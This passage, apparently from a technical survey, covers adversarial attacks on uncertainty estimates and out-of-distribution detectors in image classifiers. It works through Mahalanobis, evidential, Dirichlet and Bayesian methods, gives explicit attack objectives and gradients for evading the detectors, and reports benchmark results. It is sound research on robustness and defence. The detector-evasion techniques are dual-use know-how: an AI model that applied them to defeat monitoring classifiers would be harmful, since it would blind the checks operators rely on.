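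Mukhoti and colleagues compared several of these scores on untampered images, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC figures, in per cent, are averages over 25 runs, and Tiny ImageNet is a collection of reduced ImageNet photographs:

| Uncertainty score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ, kernel distance | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
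| SNGP, predictive entropy | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU, feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU roughly matched an ensemble of five networks with a fraction of the compute, while DUQ did no better than softmax entropy. These results come from the DDU team's own experiments, which did not include any attacks.

### What the threshold controls

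Practitioners usually set a detector's threshold by computing the distance for held-out normal images and choosing the value that only 5% of them exceed. About 5% of new normal images from the same source will also exceed it, by the ranking argument that underlies conformal prediction. In the two-feature example, a threshold of 3 would give false alarms on about 1.1% of normal images if the features were Gaussian.

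The false-alarm rate is measured only on normal images, so a detector with a low rate could still miss any share of OOD or attacked images, from none to all. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, set a Mahalanobis detector to 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10 and found that it missed 30% of unmodified SVHN images. An attacker can also look for inputs whose distance falls below the threshold, without changing the 5% false-alarm rate on normal images.

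### Why a differentiable detector invites attack

Suppose an OOD image has the features (0, 2) from the earlier example, at distance 4. The attacker can get under the threshold of 3 by moving the features to (0, 1.4), a shift of 0.6. If the network magnifies input changes fifty-fold in that direction, an input change of length 0.012 is enough. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this is about three of the 255 brightness steps if the attacker changes a single value, or about a twentieth of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Spectral normalisation limits this magnification.

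An attacker who wants an OOD image to pass as normal can minimise the distance alone:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; d^2(x+\delta)$$

To get a wrong label past the detector, the attacker adds the classification loss for the desired label $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, t) + \lambda\, d^2(x+\delta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts relative to the label. PGD can solve both problems, because the distance is a smooth function of the features and the features have a gradient with respect to the pixels. With $J$ for the matrix that says how fast each feature changes with each input value, the gradient is

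$$\nabla_x d^2 = 2\,J^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The attacker can treat the detector as one more layer on top of the network, so the software that trained the network can compute this gradient automatically. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ also helps the attacker, who makes the fastest progress in the directions where the detector is most sensitive. For example, the squared distance is sixteen times as steep at (0, 2) as at (2, 0).

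The pre-processing step of Lee and colleagues already computes this gradient for every image and shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance. This is one step of the attack, so an attacker only needs to repeat it.

A nearest-neighbour score is slightly harder to attack because the $k$-th neighbour can change from one step to the next. The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing one training image and moving the input's features towards that image's features.

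### A history of broken detectors

Detectors had a poor record before the Mahalanobis method appeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who defeated the detector based on dropout variance, bypassed ten detection methods. According to Kamoi and Kobayashi, the methods that were relatively easy to bypass included one that analysed the principal components of the features and one based on kernel density, a score that is high when many training images of the predicted class have similar features.

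Kernel density did badly in one case even without an adaptive attacker. Lee and colleagues combined it with the softmax confidence and tuned the combined detector on images from the fast gradient sign method. Against an iterative version of the same attack, it had an AUROC of 3.1% on one CIFAR-10 network, which means the detector nearly always rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The repeated steps had probably pushed the features deep into the wrong class, where many training images lie. The Mahalanobis detector, tuned the same way, had an AUROC of 99.5%.

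That is an impressive result against an attack the detector had not been tuned on. But all four attacks in the comparison were designed only to change the label, not to reduce the distance.

### Two attacks on the same detector

Lee and colleagues tested an attack aimed at their own detector. They assumed an attacker who knows the class means and the covariance, and generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. One version of the attack used only the final features, and the other used the output of every block of the network. The resulting images looked like random noise, yet the network assigned them to the chosen class. Lee and colleagues reported that their detector still separated these images from CIFAR-10 photographs better than the rival detectors did, and concluded that it was robust.

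The test was weaker than this conclusion suggests. The objective they give for the attack leaves out the learned layer weights and the pre-processing step, although they found that step very useful for catching the generated images. An adaptive attacker would minimise the complete detector's score.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, came closer to doing so, using the pretrained networks that Lee and colleagues had released. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they started from random noise and changed it, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 10, until its distance score matched that of the test image. The detector's AUROC was then 50.0%, no better than guessing. The result was the same for CIFAR-100, and pre-processing made no difference. The attack is designed to produce exactly 50%, because each noise image is given the same score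 as a real one. An attacker who kept minimising the score could presumably push the AUROC lower.

In a second version, Liang and colleagues matched the feature vectors from all the layers instead of the score. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 46.7% without pre-processing and 17.9% with it. Pre-processing had greatly improved detection of SVHN images, but here it made the noise look more normal than most real photographs.

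The two papers tested slightly different detectors. Liang and colleagues used an unweighted average of the layers' distances, arguing that the OOD examples needed to learn the weights aren't available in practice. Their result therefore doesn't strictly refute the claim about the weighted detector. But a weighted sum is as easy to differentiate as an unweighted average, so there is no obvious reason a white-box attack would fail against it.

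Both attacks produced images that a person would recognise as noise, though this matters less in a system that runs unattended. An attack can also start from a real image. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues altered a single chest X-ray to match the final features of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in turn, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 5. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about three brightness steps per value. In most cases the average error in the match was below 0.1% of the largest feature value. They scored these images by their largest softmax probability rather than by Mahalanobis distance, and the AUROC was 64.3%, so even such small errors left enough information for detection to be somewhat better than chance.

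#### Many images, few features

Liang and colleagues attribute their results to information lost inside the network. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and the network they used condenses them into 512 features, so a huge number of different images must share the same features. Similarly, a network that only added two pixel values would give the same result for (0.2, 0.6) as for (0.8, 0), and no score computed from the sum could distinguish them. Any detector that works from the features alone has this limitation, whether it uses a Mahalanobis distance, the nearest neighbours, a density, a kernel or a Gaussian process, because images with identical features get identical scores.

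Counting images in this way shows that many images must share features, but not that a given photograph shares its features with an OOD image, or that a small perturbation can turn one into the other. The experiments established those two points for noise and a few medical images.

Liang and colleagues tested their attack on ten OOD detection methods and defeated nine. The one that withstood it is a certified method that models the density of the pixels without reducing them to features. They also argue that the attack would fail against detectors that reconstruct the image from its features and compare the result with the original. A noise image with the features of a cat would be reconstructed as a cat, which looks nothing like the noise. They did not test this, and an adaptive attacker would presumably minimise the reconstruction error instead.

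### Large changes that keep the label

Borji reverses the usual rules for an adversarial perturbation. The change must be large and the label must stay the same:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 \ge \epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

In this formula, $f(x')$ is the predicted label and $y$ is the correct one. If a step would bring the image closer to the original than the minimum distance, the attack moves it back out to that distance. As $\epsilon_l$ grows, a CIFAR-10 photograph turns into coloured noise, while the network keeps giving the original label with almost full confidence. At a length of 12, which is about 55 brightness steps per value if spread evenly, five people in a pilot recognised 9% of the images and chose "cannot tell" for 78%.

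The network's answer counts as correct, so neither accuracy nor calibration reveals a problem. But the image no longer shows anything recognisable, so an OOD detector should flag it. The Mahalanobis detector, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged 100% of these images when the attacker did not try to evade it, while detectors based on softmax confidence flagged none.

Borji then added the distance to the attack's objective, with the weight $\lambda$ from the combined formula above:

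| Weight $\lambda$ | Images that kept their label | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

The perturbations stayed as large as before. The attack began to fail to produce the intended label only when the weight was much larger than necessary. Kamoi and Kobayashi's findings suggest why evasion was so easy. If the detector relies on directions that the classifier hardly uses, an attacker can correct the features in those directions without affecting the label.

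The attack worked just as well against a second detector, which Borji had fitted to different images. The attacker therefore does not need to know the detector's class means or covariance, probably because two samples from the same source give similar values. The attacker does need the network's weights to compute gradients. Without them, even keeping the label unchanged is difficult. When Borji made images using one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another, the second network assigned the original label to only about half.

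These results do not carry over directly to small perturbations. Borji's attacker must use perturbations of at least a minimum length but has no maximum, which leaves far more room to adjust the features than a budget of 8/255. The same detector caught 98% of ordinary PGD images, which were optimised only to change the label. Borji did not test an attacker who minimises the distance within a small budget, so it is unclear how well the detector would protect against one.

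Changing the network did not help. On a network trained on attacked images, the smallest penalty again cut detection from 100% to 0%. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the detector flagged only 43% of the images before the attacker accounted for it and almost none afterward.

Borji also tried other detectors on the original network. An attack on the shared-covariance detector also defeated one with a separate covariance for each class, as in DDU. A Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images, so checking several layers makes the attack a little harder. When the attack's objective included that layer, the detection rate there also fell to 0%, and all the images kept their labels.

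A nearest-neighbour detector using cosine similarity flagged none of the images, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest features, so small shifts in the low-variance directions barely change it. For example, with the earlier variances of 4 and 0.25 but the class mean at (10, 0), the feature vector (10, 2) still lies at a Mahalanobis distance of 4, yet its cosine similarity to the mean is 0.98.

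The detector with a separate covariance for each class caught none of the adapted images when its threshold was set on held-out images, with a false alarm rate of 4%. It had earlier seemed to resist the attack, flagging 100% of the adapted images at every weight $\lambda$, but Borji had set that threshold on the same images used to fit the covariances. Those images lay unusually close to their class means, which made the threshold too strict, and the detector also flagged 77% of new, normal images.

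## Softmax and Dirichlet confidence under attack

The uncertainty scores that are easiest to compute come from the network's output layer and need no stored training features. An ordinary classifier uses its largest softmax probability, and an evidential or posterior network uses the total evidence behind its prediction. An attacker can compute gradients of both scores as easily as those of a feature distance.

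### Probabilities and the evidence behind them

Evidential and posterior networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With $K$ classes there are $K$ positive parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$. They determine a mean $\bar p$, which serves as the predicted class probabilities, and a precision $\alpha_0$, which measures how tightly the distribution concentrates around that mean:

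$$\bar p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \alpha_c$$

In an evidential network, $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$, where $e_c \ge 0$ is the evidence for class $c$. The uncertainty score is often the vacuity, $K/\alpha_0$, which is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox. A blurred photograph that resembles many training images of all three animals might get the Dirichlet parameters (50, 50, 50), while a photograph of a lorry, which resembles none of the training images, gets (1, 1, 1). The mean probability is one third per class in both cases, so the largest probability cannot distinguish the two photographs. The precision, which is 150 for the blurred animal and 3 for the lorry, separates uncertainty due to overlapping classes from uncertainty due to unfamiliar input. The corresponding vacuities are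 0.02 and 1, and the standard deviations of the probability of "cat" are 0.04 and 0.24.

The evidence depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. If the network computes evidence as $e_c = \exp(z_c)$, logits of 11 and 8 give a total of about 63,000, while logits of −8 and −11 give the same softmax probabilities but a total of less than 0.001. An attacker can therefore increase the evidence for an unfamiliar image by raising all its logits together.

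Training images are labelled with a class but not with a correct amount of evidence, so the training method has to produce sensible evidence indirectly. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, warns that well-behaved uncertainty estimates can be hard to obtain. It lists remedies such as training on OOD examples and distilling an ensemble into a single network.

### Reversing the order of confidence

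Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack on confidence that leaves every predicted label unchanged. They call it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the confidence in the label the network predicts for $x$. The attack takes one step:

$$\tilde x = x - s\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \kappa(x)$$

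Here $s$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so the attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. If the step changes the predicted label, the attacker halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, the attacker leaves the image unchanged. In one demonstration, a network labelled images of a tank and a pair of binoculars both as "tank", but was highly confident only about the real tank. After the attack, it was more confident in the label for the binoculars than in the label for the tank.

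As in the calibration attacks of Obadinma and colleagues, the predicted labels stay the same, so monitoring accuracy, or any other statistic computed from the labels alone, detects nothing. A monitor would have to check the accuracy of the accepted predictions separately, which requires their true labels.

The attack also works with smaller perturbations than a label attack needs, because no image has to cross a class boundary. It does damage as soon as a wrong prediction gets a higher confidence than a correct one.

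Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their black-box attacker computed gradients on ten substitute networks, all of the ResNet50 type, and queried the target only for its predicted labels. To measure the damage, they ranked the images by confidence, computed the error rate among the accepted images at every possible acceptance rate, and averaged. A random ranking would give the network's overall error rate. The budgets limit the change in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

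| Network | Overall error rate | Average error among accepted, no attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

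With a budget of 0.005, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps, the attack made ResNet50's confidence much worse than a random ranking, while the other four networks' confidence was still slightly better than random. The attack probably affected ResNet50 most because the substitutes had the same architecture. At 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, confidence was worse than random for all five networks.

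With white-box access, a perturbation of 0.005 was enough to harm EfficientNetB0 more. Almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Since the network misclassifies only 22% of the images, this is close to the worst possible ranking by confidence.

SelectiveNet, which has an extra output that learns which predictions to accept and which to reject, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, one version accepted 78% of the images with an error rate of 0.67%. A white-box attack on the extra output raised the error rate to 7.72%, and an attack on the softmax probability raised it to 8.29%, even though SelectiveNet does not use that probability to decide what to accept.

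ACE's main weakness is that the attacker has to know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a stand-in for the true labels. Some attackers would not care whether predictions are correct, such as one who wants a lender to be confident in every loan approval. The figures may understate the danger, since ACE computes the gradient only once and an iterative version would probably do more damage.

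### Four Dirichlet networks and three tasks

A Dirichlet network might be expected to do better, since it has a separate measure of unfamiliarity. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds, which differ in how they learn $\alpha$:

- PriorNet trains on OOD images as well as ordinary ones and learns to output a flat Dirichlet, with every $\alpha_c = 1$, for the OOD images.
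- PostNet estimates the density of the training data, so that inputs in sparse regions get little evidence.
- DDNet first trains an ensemble and then fits a Dirichlet to the spread of its members' predictions.
- EvNet, an evidential network, minimises the expected squared error between the true label and the class probabilities under the Dirichlet.

Kopetzki and colleagues ran experiments on two image datasets and two numerical tabular datasets. They mostly measured uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which is highest when the distribution is flat. They attacked with PGD under $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.1 to 4. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about two brightness steps.

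They scored all three tasks by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected inputs that belong to the class being sought, and recall is the share of that class that is selected. Unlike AUROC, this score depends on how common the class is, and a random ranking scores roughly the class's share of the data.

#### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Without an attack, the four networks scored between 92.9 and 98.7 on CIFAR-10 at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Under a PGD label attack with a budget of 0.5, PostNet's score fell from 98.7 to 7.8 and EvNet's from 97.9 to 10.2.

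These drops overstate the harm to the uncertainty estimates. Correct predictions appear to be the positive class in these scores, and a successful label attack leaves few of them. The scores would therefore fall sharply even if the estimates ranked predictions as well as before. Still, users can no longer assume that a confident prediction is probably correct.

#### Detecting attacked images

The second task was to tell attacked images from clean ones. If the two are equally common, a random ranking scores 50 and a completely reversed ranking scores about 31. On CIFAR-10, PostNet scored 66.9 at a budget of 0.2 but 31.2 at a budget of 4, so it was more certain about nearly every attacked image than about the clean ones. DDNet fell to 31.4 and PriorNet to 35.4. EvNet's highest score was 48.4.

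Larger perturbations were not reliably easier to detect, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected that moving an image further from the training data would make them so. The attack targeted only the label, but moving an image further towards a wrong class also raises the evidence for that class. In one of their examples, small changes made the model classify a frog as a deer or a bird with precision at least as high as for the original image. Attacks with the single-step fast gradient sign method were easier to detect with PostNet and DDNet, so testing with that attack alone would have given a misleadingly good result.

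#### Telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones

For the third task, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the uncertainty score itself. In one experiment they raised the uncertainty of CIFAR-10 images, and in another they lowered that of SVHN house numbers, always leaving the other dataset untouched. These are the precision-recall scores for separating the two:

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10 attacked, budget 0.5 | SVHN attacked, budget 0.1 | SVHN attacked, budget 0.5 |
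|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |

At larger budgets, several scores levelled off at 15.4. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN test images, with CIFAR-10 as the positive class, a completely reversed ranking would score 15.4 and a random ranking would score 28. In that case, most of the networks already scored below random at a budget of 0.5.

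PriorNet had the lowest score even without an attack. It was trained with CIFAR-100 images as its OOD examples, and this training apparently did not generalize to images of house numbers.

On one of the numerical datasets, a set of electric motor measurements, attacks on OOD inputs lowered PostNet's score from 74.5 to 32.1 at a budget of 0.5, yet the score was 99.4 at a budget of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues credit PostNet's density estimate, which works better on such data. But a budget of 4 permits every perturbation that a budget of 0.5 permits, so a competent attacker could do at least as much damage with it. The high score therefore shows that PGD searched badly, and PostNet is no safer at the larger budget.

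In the conference version of their paper, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training had only a minor effect, but that taking medians over noisy copies of the input helped significantly.

### Penalising misplaced evidence

A network that assigns too much evidence to wrong classes will be confident when an attack changes its prediction. Evidential training therefore often includes a penalty on evidence for incorrect classes. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) examined the effect of this penalty under attack by training evidential networks on CIFAR-100 and perturbing the test images with the fast gradient sign method.

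Without the penalty, accuracy fell as the perturbation grew, but vacuity stayed low, so the network remained confident in its wrong answers. With a strong penalty, vacuity was higher on the attacked images, but accuracy was lower.

The loss of accuracy comes from the way evidential networks learn. With one common loss, the gradient for the logit of the true class $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_0} - \frac{1}{\alpha_y}\right)\frac{\partial e_y}{\partial z_y}$$

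If evidence is the exponential of the logit, the last factor equals the evidence. With three classes and evidence of 0.001 for each, the gradient is about −0.0007. A softmax classifier that gives each class one third has a gradient of −0.67, about a thousand times as large. A training image with almost no evidence therefore barely changes the evidential network, even though its label is known. The penalty increases the number of such images.

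Pandey and colleagues add a term, weighted by the vacuity, that raises the true class's logit when it is negative. At a high penalty strength, this lifted CIFAR-100 accuracy from 34.3% to about 70%, but the network became underconfident, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. An inaccurate classifier can have a smaller calibration error, as the network without the term did. Its average gap was only 1.6 points, although it gave nearly uniform predictions for many images.

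The rise in vacuity under attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attack took a single step and targeted the label, with no term in its objective to keep vacuity low. An adaptive attacker would add such a term, as Kopetzki and colleagues did with differential entropy.

### Would more passes have helped?

Averaging over several networks gave some protection against ACE when the attacker had no access to the weights. With ResNet50 substitutes and a budget of 0.005, the average error among accepted predictions rose to 27.9% for an ensemble of five ResNet50s, compared with 43.7% for a single one. Even the ensemble's error was worse than the 22.4% that a random ranking would give. With white-box access, the same budget raised this error to about eight times its value before the attack, although larger ensembles were more robust than small ones. For dropout, Galil and El-Yaniv found practically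 no difference between 10 and 30 passes.

Bayesian neural networks average predictions over weights sampled from a distribution inferred from the training data, and several papers had claimed that this makes them robust to attack. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined these claims in *Attacking Bayes* and found errors in the published code. All the implementations applied softmax twice, which distorted the gradients the attacker relied on. In one case, numerical overflow also turned many gradients into zeros. After the errors were corrected, one Bayesian network's accuracy on attacked handwritten digits fell from the reported 97% to 2.2%.

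Feng and colleagues then trained networks with four inference methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact, draws samples that approach the true distribution over weights. The other three were dropout and two forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution over either the weights or the functions they produce. The attacker used 40 steps of PGD under standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets. At each step, the attacker averaged the predictions of ten weight samples, which was enough even though the defender averaged over 100.

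The attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 4–5% for the three methods that could handle a network of the size used. An ordinary network with fixed weights had 4.7% accuracy under attack, so Bayesian averaging made no real difference to accuracy.

To test the uncertainty estimates, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary inputs and inputs the system should reject. They averaged the accuracy on accepted inputs over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector scores about 87.5, a random one 50, and one that rejects all the ordinary inputs first 12.5. The table shows the results for networks trained on handwritten digits, with an attack budget of 0.3. In the first test, the attacker changed the predicted label and then used another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. In the second, the inputs to reject were pictures of clothing, and the attacker only lowered the network's uncertainty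 about them.

| Inference method | Rejecting attacked digits | Rejecting clothing, no attack | Rejecting clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Dropout | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| Variational, over weights | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| Variational, over functions | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |

On CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data and an attack budget of 8/255, the scores of the three tested methods fell from between 77 and 81 to about 15. Even an attack aimed only at the label made detection of attacked CIFAR-10 images much worse than random, with scores between 19 and 23.

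Feng and colleagues conclude that all four methods fail, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did noticeably better than the approximations. It stayed above random at rejecting attacked digits. In the same test on pictures of clothing, it scored 41.3, which is below random but still the best of the four. More exact inference may therefore offer some resistance to attack. The network in these tests had only about 100,000 weights, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs too much computation for larger ones, so nobody knows whether the advantage would persist in a network of practical size.

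## Smoothness constraints in distance-aware networks and how they fare under attack

Attacks on feature distances work because a network can magnify a small change in the input, so one defence is to limit the magnification. DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU all try to do this during training. They were designed to detect OOD inputs that nobody had tampered with, and resistance to attack was at most a hoped-for side effect. When researchers attacked DUQ, SNGP and DUE, each lost most of its ability to reject OOD images on at least one dataset.

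### The two-sided condition

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function can produce. If a network $h$ turns images into features and has the Lipschitz constant $M$, then for every pair of images

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le M\,\|x-x'\|$$

With $M = 50$, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.01 moves the features by at most 0.5.

A low Lipschitz constant is not enough for a good detector. A network that gives every image the same features has a constant of zero, and no perturbation can move its features, but it cannot tell a cat from a house number. Distance-aware methods therefore add a lower limit $m$, which gives the two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, condition:

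$$m\,\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le M\,\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0 < m \le M$$

If $m$ is 0.2, two images at a distance of 10 have features that lie at least 2 apart.

Both limits would help against an overconfidence attack. The upper limit restricts how far a perturbation can move the features, and the lower limit keeps an OOD image from reaching the features of a training image. Suppose the OOD image lies at least 10 from every training image and the attacker can move it by 1. The perturbed image is still at least 9 away, so with a lower limit of 0.2 times the input distance, its features lie at least 1.8 from those of any training image.

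A network that reduces an image to fewer features than it has pixel values cannot meet the lower limit for all possible images, because some different images must then have the same features. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* requires the limit to hold only on the data manifold, which is roughly the set of realistic inputs, but an attacker can use inputs outside that set.

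Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what an image shows. Two photographs of cats can differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a cat and one of a house number. A network that preserved pixel distances exactly would detect unfamiliar images no better than a detector that compared raw pixels. The methods therefore need features that ignore some differences between images and preserve others.

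### How features collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Classifiers are prone to it because they only need to separate their own classes. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith et al., 2020), which introduced DUQ, gives an example with two measurements, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second measurement. If that measurement was always close to 0 in training and is 1,000 in a new input, the classifier's features may show nothing unusual.

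Whether a detector should flag that input depends on what the second measurement means. An extreme medical reading probably matters, but the temperature on a distant planet doesn't. Forcing a network to respond to every change in its input can make classification harder, because the network then has to represent changes unrelated to the label.

Training can also encourage collapse directly. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DUE, examined networks with a Gaussian process as the output layer. The training objective for these networks includes a complexity penalty, the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between the training images' features. For two images with similarity $s$, ignoring the noise term, the determinant is $1-s^2$. It is 1 when the features have nothing in common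 and 0 when they coincide, so the network can lower the penalty by pushing features together.

They then compared constrained and unconstrained networks at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. One earlier Gaussian-process method had an AUROC of 49.8% without the two-sided constraint, which is no better than guessing, and 95.9% with it. Another improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. The comparison exaggerates the constraint's effect by an unknown amount because the unconstrained networks also had an older architecture, although they were only about two percentage points less accurate.

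### DUQ's gradient penalty

DUQ encourages the two-sided condition by adding a term to the training loss. With $K_c$ for the kernel value of class $c$, which is high when the features lie close to that class's centroid, the term is

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|_2^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the sum of the kernel values changes with the input. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when it is longer or shorter. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the classification loss.

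DUQ uses a two-sided penalty, which shrinks gradients that are too large and enlarges those that are too small. A one-sided penalty, which only shrinks large gradients, would be enough to make the network smooth, but it gave clearly worse uncertainty estimates on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. Enlarging small gradients departs from earlier research, which pushed gradients towards zero to make networks robust to attack.

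Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for the penalty's benefit speculative. The gradient points in only one direction of a 3,072-dimensional space, and the penalty does not enforce sensitivity in directions at right angles to it, so it is mathematically possible for the features to collapse anyway.

The upper limit has a similar gap. Suppose a small change to an image raises the kernel value for "cat" at a rate of 5 and lowers the value for "dog" at the same rate. The sum stays the same, so the penalty does not detect this change. But DUQ's uncertainty depends on the largest kernel value, so it changes quickly if that value is the one for "cat".

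The penalty is also hard to train with. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and attributes this to the penalty. Spectral normalisation made training possible, but DDU still trained more stably. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead removes the penalty from DUQ and builds both limits into the network's architecture.

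### Spectral normalisation

SNGP, DUE and DDU control the weights instead of the gradient. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, which stretches some directions more than others. The largest stretching factor is the matrix's spectral norm. Spectral normalisation estimates this number, $\hat\lambda$, after each training step and rescales the matrix if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$:

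$$W \leftarrow \begin{cases} (c/\hat\lambda)\,W & \text{if } \hat\lambda > c \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a layer stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, rescaling with $c = 0.95$ reduces these factors to 0.95 and about 0.32. Because rescaling shrinks both directions, it cannot prevent collapse by itself.

Computing the spectral norm exactly at every step would take too long, so the methods estimate it by power iteration. This starts with an arbitrary vector and multiplies it alternately by $W^\top$ and $W$, rescaling it to length 1 each time. The vector's component in the direction that $W$ stretches most grows fastest and soon dominates. The estimate is the factor by which $W$ then stretches the vector.

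For the layer with factors of 3 and 1, starting from equal parts of both directions, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The estimate approaches the true value of 3 from below, so stopping early leaves the layer slightly above its limit. After one round, the rescaled layer's largest factor would be 0.995 instead of 0.95. SNGP uses one round per training step, which works because the weights change little between steps and each round can start from the previous vector.

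The estimate is less reliable for convolutions, the main layers in an image classifier. For convolutions with kernels larger than one pixel, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that can underestimate the spectral norm but never overestimate it, so the true norm may exceed $c$.

Residual connections are meant to provide the lower limit. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$, where $x$ is its input and $g$ is the function its layers compute. As long as $g$ changes more slowly than $x$, it cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty estimation, describes the resulting features in DDU as "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

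### What the limits guarantee in a residual network

Suppose that $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c$, with $c < 1$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the outputs of the block differ by $x-x'$ plus $g(x)-g(x')$. The second term can be at most $c$ times as long as the first. In the best case for an attacker who wants to move the features, both terms point the same way, and the block stretches the difference by $1+c$. In the worst case for the detector, they point in opposite directions, and the difference shrinks by a factor of $1-c$:

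$$(1-c)\|x-x'\| \le \|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\| \le (1+c)\|x-x'\|$$

Each further block can stretch or shrink the result again, so for $L$ blocks the limits are

$$m = (1-c)^L \quad\text{and}\quad M = (1+c)^L$$

For eight blocks, they are:

| Limit $c$ on each block | Lower limit $m$ | Upper limit $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 0.00000000004 | 209 |
| 6 | none | 5.8 million |

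With $c = 0.95$, two images at a distance of 1 could have features that differ by only $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic would usually round away. The upper limit allows the distance to grow 209-fold. A small $c$ would give useful limits, but it keeps each block close to copying its input, which reduces what the network can learn.

These are worst-case limits, and a trained network may do much better, because the direction that one block stretches most is unlikely to be the one that every later block stretches most. But an attacker looks for directions that many blocks stretch strongly, so average behaviour is little reassurance.

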